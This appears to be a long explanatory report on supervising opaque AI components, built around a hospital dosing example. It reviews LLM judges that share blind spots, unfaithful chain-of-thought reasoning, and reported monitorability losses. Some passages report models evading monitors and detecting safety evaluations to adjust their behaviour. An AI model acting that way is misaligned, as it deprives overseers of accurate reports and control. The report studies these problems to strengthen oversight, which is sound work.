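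They then used some models to mark others' answers without an answer key. A judge passes a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. A hospital that used an older model to supervise a better one could expect the older model to block some correct doses.

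Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simple version of the score, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The version Goel and colleagues used also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and the probability it gave each option.

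Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models, again without an answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained significant. Across 130 models, similarity also rose with ability. The tests show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent, but they covered older models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often today's supervisors miss an agent's mistakes.

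A very different supervisor also has a drawback, because it may misread the other model's reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that a monitor's accuracy falls short of an ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far its judgements differ from the ideal ones. If ε is 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

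One source of ε is the monitor's poor understanding of how the supervised system's reasoning relates to its output. Using a copy of the supervised model as the monitor eliminates this source. The result concerns how well a monitor interprets what it reads, so a copy may still accept a false medical belief it shares with the original. Designers with enough resources could run both a copy and a different model, and send disagreements to a person.

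### Reviewing its own work

Early experiments with self-review gave mixed results. As Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, a 2023 method called Self-Refine improved some answers by having a model criticise its own drafts. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers had overstated the benefits, partly by making unfair comparisons.

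Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and found that the benefit of self-review depends heavily on the task. It worked best on logic puzzles in which a model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a formula holds. Such puzzles can be hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. On average, a second pass removed about 66 percent of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from 76 to 94 percent correct and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

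When the same model reviewed its answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75 percent of them but changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy slipped from 35 to 34.5 percent. In a word game with no single right answer, it replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower. A hospital would therefore need to know how many correct doses a self-review changes, as well as how many mistakes it fixes.

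The second pass also gave each model extra computing time. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with other uses of that time, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one. Some of the gains may therefore have come from making a second attempt rather than from finding the mistake in the first.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models fail to correct mistakes because they can't recognise them. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He then calculated a "blind spot":

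blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 60 percent of errors in the user's message but only 21 percent of errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without special reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Tsui traced the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting their own mistake.

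When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so a change of wording may not fix most real errors. The inserted errors were probably easier to recognise than the ones models make themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models, including those with no special reasoning training, can recover from inserted errors. Neither result shows that a model can reliably find a mistake that follows from its own false belief. SOFAI-LM avoided that difficulty by giving its language model corrections from an outside checker.

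### Self-reports of confidence and internal states

A supervisor could ask the component whether something has gone wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested this by having models state their confidence as they worked through problems. Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model, stated confidence that distinguished right steps from wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 0.500 on the scale Bailo used for the Doom players. Its stated confidence did not drop noticeably at the errors either.

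Yet inserting an expression of uncertainty into the text changed how the models continued, even though they had failed to produce one themselves. That favours a supervisor that supplies the warning from outside, provided it has some independent way to detect the error.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic asked the more basic question of whether a model's report about its internal state can depend on that state at all. He recorded the internal activity of Claude models while they read a request about one word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern associated with dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted only if the model said yes and identified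 the concept before mentioning the word in any other way.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and position, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. This is good evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state, because the conversation gave no clue to the word. But Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm". When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the pattern.

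If a supervisor had a detection rate of 20 percent with few false alarms, a "yes" would be worth investigating, but a "no" would mean very little. The test also used a single artificial concept. The dosing network's reliance on body weight instead of kidney function is a much more complicated fact about its internal workings, and these trials don't show that a model could report it. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested and did best, so later models may do better.

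### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A model's chain of thought is called faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

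In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answers in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A hospital that switches models therefore can't assume that the new model's reasoning will be as informative as the old one's.

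The result also depends on the classification method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies may come only from how each study classified its cases.

In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a supervisor that reads only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

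Reasoning that is sometimes unfaithful can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can reveal dangerous behaviour without exactly matching the model's internal computation. A model can adopt option B without mentioning the hint, but planning a twenty-step theft of customer data would probably be harder without writing down some of the steps. The hint experiments are therefore better evidence about small influences than about long plans. The evidence supports raising an alarm when written reasoning shows signs of danger, but not treating the absence of such signs as proof that nothing is wrong.

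### What OpenAI reports about its monitors

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, states that the company monitors all outside use of the model that involves software tools, and that this monitoring takes significant computing power. Inside the company, OpenAI monitors complete records of the model's work, including its chain of thought. It regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

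In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

The same document reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased. The model's technical report, or system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that it is "significantly lower" than for GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape detection, mostly in tests that instructed it to.

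These findings make the halved number of flags harder to interpret. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or its reasoning may have contained less for the monitor to flag. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, which supports the first explanation. To separate the two explanations, the company could publish how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour by each model.

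Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal data through the same layers repeatedly so that they can do more work between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that other companies might extend until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

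OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One existing option is to monitor the model's actions. A command to delete a file appears in the log whether or not the reasoning mentions it, and a program can hold the command until a supervisor has checked it. However, the purpose of an action is often unclear from the action alone. The same command may clear out temporary files or destroy evidence, and readable reasoning is one of the few things that could help a supervisor tell which.

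## Does the supervisor inherit the opacity of what it supervises?

A hospital that uses a language model to check its dosing network has two components that nobody can interpret. Critics of supervisory layers conclude that supervision only moves the opacity up a level. There are at least five arguments for this conclusion, which people often treat as one. Some apply only to certain designs, and a reply that answers one may not answer another.

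| Argument | Claim | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The supervisor is itself a network. | A language model blocks the 80 mg order, and nobody can say exactly why. |
| Input | The supervisor's rules are readable, but a network supplies the facts. | The kidney value that triggers the 50 mg ceiling is a network's estimate. |
| Testimony | The supervisor relies on explanations that may not give the real reasons. | The network's explanation cites healthy kidneys, but body weight determined the dose. |
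| Complexity | Judging a system takes a model as complex as the system. | Only a network as good as the first could tell whether 80 mg is wrong. |
| Regress | The supervisor needs a supervisor of its own. | Somebody has to check the program that checks the doses. |

### Opaque to whom, and about what?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that he traced it to computations with more relevant steps than a person can follow. A supervisor that compares 80 with 50 performs one step, while the network that produced the 80 may have performed millions of multiplications. By this standard, a supervisor can be transparent even if the component below it is not.

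*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system may be opaque to one person and clear to another. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided" to decline a credit card, although the bank could find out why, which the paper calls shallow opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because their users lack the training to question them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because not even their developers can understand them.

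A doctor who sees only "order blocked" faces the shallow kind of opacity, because a pharmacist can look up the dose ceiling and tell her the rule. No one in the hospital can explain why the network chose 80 mg. Adding the rule doesn't change that, but the hospital can always explain the block. A supervisor can therefore be readable without making the component it supervises readable.

### When the supervisor is a network

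The argument from construction is correct for classifiers, language-model judges and learned simulators. Nobody can tell how their networks represent a given case, a problem that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls "representational opacity", using Humphreys's term. The argument does not hold for all supervisors, because Arkin's governor, SOFAI's arbitration rule and a classical shield can all work without a network of their own.

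A network supervisor can also become harder to understand when its supplier updates it. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes cases in which an updated system gives a different output for the same input and the user cannot understand why. Suppose the June version of a language-model supervisor stops the 80 mg order, and the July version allows it for the same patient. The doctor can't tell whether the new version has better information about the drug or has become worse at recognising weak kidneys. If a pharmacist had instead raised a written ceiling from 50 to 90 mg, the doctor could see the change and dispute it.

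The hospital can limit the damage by restricting the supervisor's powers. If the language model can only stop an order and page a doctor, its mistakes can delay treatment or let a bad order through, but they can't create a new overdose. This restriction works even if nobody understands the model, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising bad orders.

For that, the hospital has to test the model the way scientists test an instrument. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* compares models to instruments such as microscopes. A biologist can learn how far to trust a microscope by examining slides whose contents she already knows, even if she doesn't understand the optics. The hospital can likewise run the supervisor on thousands of old orders its doctors have already judged.

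Such tests can reveal a supervisor's faults but can't show that it has none. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies the same limit in evaluations of AI systems generally, which can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. If the supervisor misses every overdose of one antibiotic, the hospital has found a blind spot, but even a supervisor that catches every overdose in the test may have a blind spot for a drug that the test left out.

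### Readable rules, unreadable facts

Suppose the laboratory is slow, so the hospital uses a network to estimate kidney function from the rest of the record. The woman's kidneys filter at 25 percent of the normal rate, but the network estimates 60 percent. The rule on weak kidneys applies only below 30 percent, so the rule base returns no ceiling and the 80 mg order goes through. The log correctly records why the rule did not apply, but it can't show why the network estimated 60 percent. Arkin's governor had the same weakness, because it relied on the robot's perception system to identify targets correctly.

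An attacker can exploit this dependence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, warns that guardrails or shields on actions cannot by themselves fully neutralise an attack that poisons perception. It adds that reliable perception doesn't remove the need for limits on planning and action. An accurate kidney value, for instance, wouldn't stop a badly trained network from proposing 80 mg.

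The argument from input is sound, but it raises a more manageable problem for the hospital than the argument from construction does. The opacity enters through one number, an estimate of something outside the network. Staff can compare it with the laboratory result when that arrives and learn how large the errors usually are. If the estimate is almost never more than 35 points too high, the rule can allow for that error, as the cart's shield did for its sensor. The estimate of 60 then counts as 25, and the ceiling applies. The drawback is that the ceiling also applies to a patient whose kidneys really do filter at 60 percent.

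The argument doesn't apply to a limit that doesn't use the disputed number. A legal maximum of 100 mg for every adult holds whatever the network estimates, although it wouldn't have stopped this order. The hospital can also look for a signal with a different source of error, such as the nurse's note that the patient has hardly passed urine. If the note and the estimate conflict, the supervisor can page the doctor without working out which is wrong.

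### Explanations as evidence

The argument from testimony applies to supervisors that read a model's reasoning, and the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out something that changed their answer. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that use AI agents, rates a reasoning trace as strong evidence against error and unintentional drift, but as no evidence against an adversary who controls the component that writes it. The ratings are expert judgement, not measurements, but the distinction is sensible because a component that errs or drifts will often show signs of it in its trace, whereas an adversary can write a trace that looks sound.

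Trained models don't fall clearly on either side of that line. Even if nobody is forging their reasoning, they can behave differently when someone is checking. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that leading models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs. A hospital that found a model's explanations honest in tests would therefore have weaker grounds for trusting them on the ward.

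However, a supervisor can test some explanations without assuming that they describe what happened inside the network. If the network's output reads "80 mg, because kidney function is normal", the supervisor can compare the stated reason with the blood test. If the test shows kidney function of 25 percent, the stated reason is false, whatever actually produced the dose.

Proof-carrying code is the strictest version of this method. A program must come with a formal proof that it obeys a safety rule, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program may run. Checking the proof is mechanical, though finding it may take great skill. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from the University Jaume I in Spain, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that the system can't carry out a safe action whose proof is too complex for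 the checker. As with a shield, somebody must also be able to state the rule formally, and the rule must be relevant to the decision. "The patient weighs 70 kg" may be true and easy to check, but it doesn't justify a dose of 80 mg.

A supervisor that restricts actions doesn't need the explanation. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, one described this approach as "box it in and prove it". The AAM/5C design also rates control over actions as strong protection, provided that every action passes through the control. The rating covers only how far the agent's actions can reach, not what it does within that range. For example, an agent with a €500 spending limit can still waste the full €500 and give a persuasive reason for doing so.

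### Several supervisors, one blind spot

Another practitioner in the interview study argued that the guardrails and the AI they guard should come from separate, independent AI systems. Software companies have long followed a similar principle by not letting developers test their own code. A second system can help answer the arguments from construction, input and testimony, because it provides a different source of evidence for catching mistakes. But separate systems may not be independent, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

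This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. A dosing network handles 100,000 orders and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Of these errors, 70 percent are ordinary, and a supervisor misses 10 percent of those. The other 30 percent fall in a blind spot that the supervisor shares with the network, and the supervisor misses 90 percent of those. Any additional supervisor of the same kind misses the same blind-spot errors, but has an independent chance of catching each ordinary one.

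| Supervision | Ordinary errors left | Blind-spot errors left | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5% |
| One supervisor | 350 | 1,350 | 1.7% |
| Two with the same blind spot | 35 | 1,350 | About 1.4% |
| Any number with the same blind spot | Close to 0 | 1,350 | Never below 1.35% |

The first supervisor removes about two-thirds of the errors, so it is well worth having even though it shares a blind spot. The second removes only 315 more. A hospital could add another ten and still send at least 1,350 wrong doses to the pharmacy, and each one might add false alarms.

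*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general formula. If two backups fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, then

P(both fail) = f₁ × f₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when the failures tend to occur in the same cases. In the example, each supervisor misses 34 percent of the errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.34 × 0.34, or about 11.6 percent, leaving 578 wrong orders. Instead, both miss 27.7 percent, leaving 1,385. The covariance is the difference between 27.7 and 11.6 percent, about 0.16. Multiplying the two failure rates would give less than half the actual number of remaining errors.

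Suppose the hospital instead adds a crude check that misses half of all errors, independently of the network and the first supervisor. Alone, it would leave 2,500 wrong orders, compared with the first supervisor's 1,700. As a second check, it leaves only 850, because it catches half of the errors the first supervisor misses. A hospital choosing a second supervisor should therefore care more about which errors it catches than about its overall accuracy.

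The blind spot may be hard to measure, because the log shows only that the network and the supervisor agreed. Pharmacists could review a random sample of the orders that passed and compare them with later blood tests. With one supervisor and no false alarms, 96,700 orders would pass, 1,700 of them wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 18 errors, about 14 of them from the blind spot. The review would find those 14 only if the pharmacists and the blood tests don't share the blind spot.

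### Must the judge be as complex as what it judges?

The argument from complexity often relies on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the states of a system. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which roughly means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator to achieve this responds according to a mapping

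h: S → R

where S contains the system's states and R the regulator's responses. In other words, it has one fixed response for each state.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator isn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them for each state gives the mapping.

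The mapping is a "model" only in a weak sense, since it can assign the same response to many states. A valve that opens when a water tank is below its target level and closes when it is above may have only two responses to thousands of different levels. If no other regulator could keep the level steadier, the valve would count as a model of the tank. Conant and Ashby also allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, although they called these "unnecessarily complex".

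The theorem also measures success by how little outcomes vary, which is odd for a safety supervisor. If a hospital withheld the drug from everyone, outcomes might vary very little but all be bad. A supervisor meant to prevent overdoses doesn't have to be optimal, either. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" and finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks.

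Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, and they offer a replacement. They count a regulator as successful if there is a non-empty set of acceptable states that the regulator and its surroundings never leave once inside it. The cart's safe set has this property when the shield is on. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

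The beliefs may be trivial, however. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has no sensors and only one state. An observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that its surroundings are in one of the acceptable states, but gains little by doing so. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues conclude that designers don't always have to start by building a model. Their theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but the doorstop is still a counterexample to the general claim that control requires a complex model.

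A fixed dose ceiling prevents one kind of harm without representing the network or much about the patient. A language model that reads the nurse's notes has to represent more. The argument from complexity is therefore weak against a supervisor that enforces a limit and much stronger against one that must decide whether 80 mg is the best dose for this woman, all things considered.

Even then, checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with SOFAI-LM's colourings and the written conditions in Epi-Logic's schemas. The hospital has no comparable test for the best dose. It can check several conditions that dose must meet, but has to leave the rest to a doctor.

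### What the undecidability results rule out

Two results from the theory of computation seem to make the argument from complexity much stronger. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, proves that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any dosing program always returns a dose of at most 50 mg. Given a calculation that may run forever, we could write a dosing program that first runs the calculation and then returns 40 mg. This program has the property exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this in every case, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

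Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is "return 40" never returns a value above 50. The theorem also does not apply to structural properties, such as Gumbau Mezquita's example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states. He accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle settle any property of one fixed, finite system.

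For a finite system, the obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A dosing network that reads age, weight and kidney function as whole numbers might face 100 × 150 × 120 records, or 1.8 million, and a computer could try them all. If the network reads an image of just 1,000 black or white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible images, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction. Engineers can still prove things about such a network when its structure allows a shortcut, but they can't use Rice's theorem to determine whether one exists.

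Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply similar reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They ask whether a program could decide in advance if running any given program on any given input would harm people. To prove that it could not, they construct a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms humans. The program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect harm detector would again solve the halting problem.

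Two details limit what the proof implies for supervisors. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it works only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. A supervisor that stops every harmful program and a few harmless ones would fail their definition, but many hospitals would still want it. Shields often work this way because they treat everything the model allows as possible.

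The constructed program also shows how preventing harm differs from predicting it. A supervisor that reads the code can't always tell whether the program will reach its final instruction, but one placed just before the actuators can let the program run and block that instruction if it arrives. The cart's shield prevents crashes in the same way, one action at a time. In real programs, however, the harmful step has no label. A dose of 80 mg can be an overdose for one patient and the right treatment for another, so the practical difficulty is defining harm, which the proof assumes someone has already done.

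Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions, because it would need unrestricted programs and the state of the world as its input. This argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could prove such a system harmless, but weaker reason to doubt that people could limit which machines it operates or how much money it spends.

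Their busy beaver example supports a more hopeful conclusion than the one they drew. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify all busy beavers, and in 2016 the case of programs with five working states was still open because mathematicians had been unable to analyse about 40 of them. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a computer-checked proof. Small programs can be extremely hard to analyse, but a problem with no general solution may still be solvable in particular cases.

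Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the use of Rice's theorem for a different reason. One machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it and return a harmless answer, while another returns the same answer without ever storing the secret. Their inputs and outputs match, but only the first machine could leak the secret to someone watching its memory. If containment depends on how a machine computes, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a program can decide it. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable under the narrower definition of Alfonseca and colleagues and suspects that it is under his own too, so his objection removes one proof but doesn't make containment easier.

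### Who supervises the supervisor?

Minsky suggested that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, which raises the question of what would watch the C-brain. Gumbau Mezquita imagines a tower of systems, each checking the one below, and argues that designers face a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so it may miss a dangerous change. But one strong enough to avoid this is itself a general AI and needs checking for the same reasons.

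His theorem assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrite itself. He concludes that no tower, however high, can certify that the system at the bottom will stay safe, because nothing certifies the supervisor at the top. The theorem doesn't cover rule-based supervisors whose code stays fixed. Its conclusion is too strong even for the towers it does cover, because the underlying result is only that no single method gives the right answer for all self-modifying programs. That doesn't rule out a proof for a particular supervisor, just as Rice's theorem didn't rule out a proof about "return 40".

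Gumbau Mezquita's reason for distrusting weaker supervisors applies mainly to testing in advance. He constructs a system that behaves well on every input the supervisor inspects and badly on one that it doesn't. A hospital that tested its network on 10,000 records could still miss a fatal dose on a record it hadn't tested. But a supervisor that checks every order before it reaches the pharmacy would check that one too, and can stop it if the dose ceiling covers the case.

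This also answers much of Gumbau Mezquita's worry about systems that change. He argues that a certificate for today's version doesn't cover tomorrow's, so only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting one. Suppose the hospital retrains its dosing network every month but keeps a fixed program that blocks any dose above 50 mg. The network's doses keep changing, but none above 50 mg gets through, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that shields can escape his theorem by restricting how the system may change, and sees the lost freedom to improve as the drawback. Here, the only restrictions are that the network can't have higher doses carried out or alter the program that blocks them.

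Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a related solution in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that designers should build the guarantee into the system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards, and that the architecture should always stop after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes each fixed system checkable in principle, but gives no method that covers every finite system at once. Even checking one system may be infeasible, as with chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. His mathematical point is fair, but a hospital only needs to check the version it is about to install, and can keep the old one running until the check is finished. If the check would take too long, the hospital can fall back on a limit that doesn't depend on the new version.

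The regress can therefore end in a program small enough for people to inspect and prove correct, provided that nobody can change it without permission. The dose comparison is such a program. Its proof doesn't cover everything it depends on, such as the processor that runs it and the blood test result it receives, so the argument from input still applies. Engineers can test the processor and recalibrate the blood analyser without another AI supervisor, so these checks don't start a new regress.

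No small program can decide whether 40 mg is right for this patient, so for that question the chain has to end with a person. The doctor is no more readable than the network, because nobody can inspect her brain and find the reason for her choice. But she can examine the patient, which gives her evidence that neither the network nor its supervisor had. The hospital can also hold her accountable for the result and has given her the authority to decide, which ends the regress without proof that she is right.

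## Does a supervisory layer keep people in control?

The hospital's chain of checks ends with a doctor who has the authority to decide and answers for the result, but this doesn't guarantee that she controls what happens to her patients. If the supervisor pages her two hundred times a night and she approves every order out of habit, she isn't making the decisions. So a layer that detects errors well may still leave the people responsible with little control.

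### What control requires

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Engineers and lawmakers had no detailed account of what the principle required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one based on the philosophy of free will.

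A person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on contributes to every decision but lacks the information to make one. Someone else may have the information and the power to act but misjudge what the machine can do.

The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person's behaviour responds to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

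The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it wasn't tracking wolves even when its answers were right.

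The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They don't have to be operating the system when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

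### The two conditions applied to a supervisor

Tracking is a condition on the whole system, so a supervisor can supply what a component lacks. If the dosing network relies only on body weight, it will propose 80 mg whether the woman's kidneys are healthy or failing. Once the hospital adds the rule base and the comparison, the order goes through if her kidneys are healthy and stops if they are failing. The system as a whole then tracks the medical reason for a lower dose, although the network still doesn't. If the blood test is missing, the system no longer tracks that reason, because the order goes through in both cases.

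The tracing condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, not how it works inside, so opacity is less of an obstacle than it might seem. A pharmacist who has tested a language-model supervisor on old orders may understand it well enough for tracing.

It is harder to ensure that the same person both understands the system and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but expect the commanders to answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both conditions, which leaves a responsibility gap.

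A supervisor can create the same kind of gap. Suppose the pharmacist knows that the rule base gives no maximum dose without a blood test, but assumes that doctors check every order anyway. The doctor feels responsible for her patients, but assumes that the supervisor stops every overdose, so she no longer looks up the kidney value herself, as she would have before the hospital installed it. She doesn't know when the rule fails, even though every rule in the layer is readable.

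In their example, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. Similarly, the hospital's order screen could display "no kidney test, ceiling not applied" whenever the protection is missing.

Researchers disagree about how close to an event a person must act to be in control of it. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro and others argue that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thought it could be enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can operate at a distance, but doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding they need. Their view is plausible for supervisory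 layers too. A pharmacist who set a dose ceiling in March has control over an order it blocks in October, provided she knew what the ceiling would and wouldn't catch.

### People, tools and organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the human side of this arrangement in more detail. Its framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people assigned to reduce the risks, the organisation that gives them time and authority, and any technology that supports them. The framework treats these people as essential and the technology, which would include a governor, a shield or a language-model monitor, as optional.

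The framework divides the oversight layer into at least three levels. This is how they might look for the dosing system:

| Level | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Doctor on duty | Each blocked order | Change, approve or cancel the order |
| Systemic | Pharmacists and engineers | Patterns over weeks or months | Change a rule or retrain the network |
| Compliance | Safety officer | Incident reports and legal duties | Require retraining or suspend the system |

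People at every level monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and pass information to other levels. A doctor who handles one order at a time may not notice that the network is wrong for every patient on a particular antibiotic. A pharmacist who reviews the month's orders can notice it, but too late for the patients already treated.

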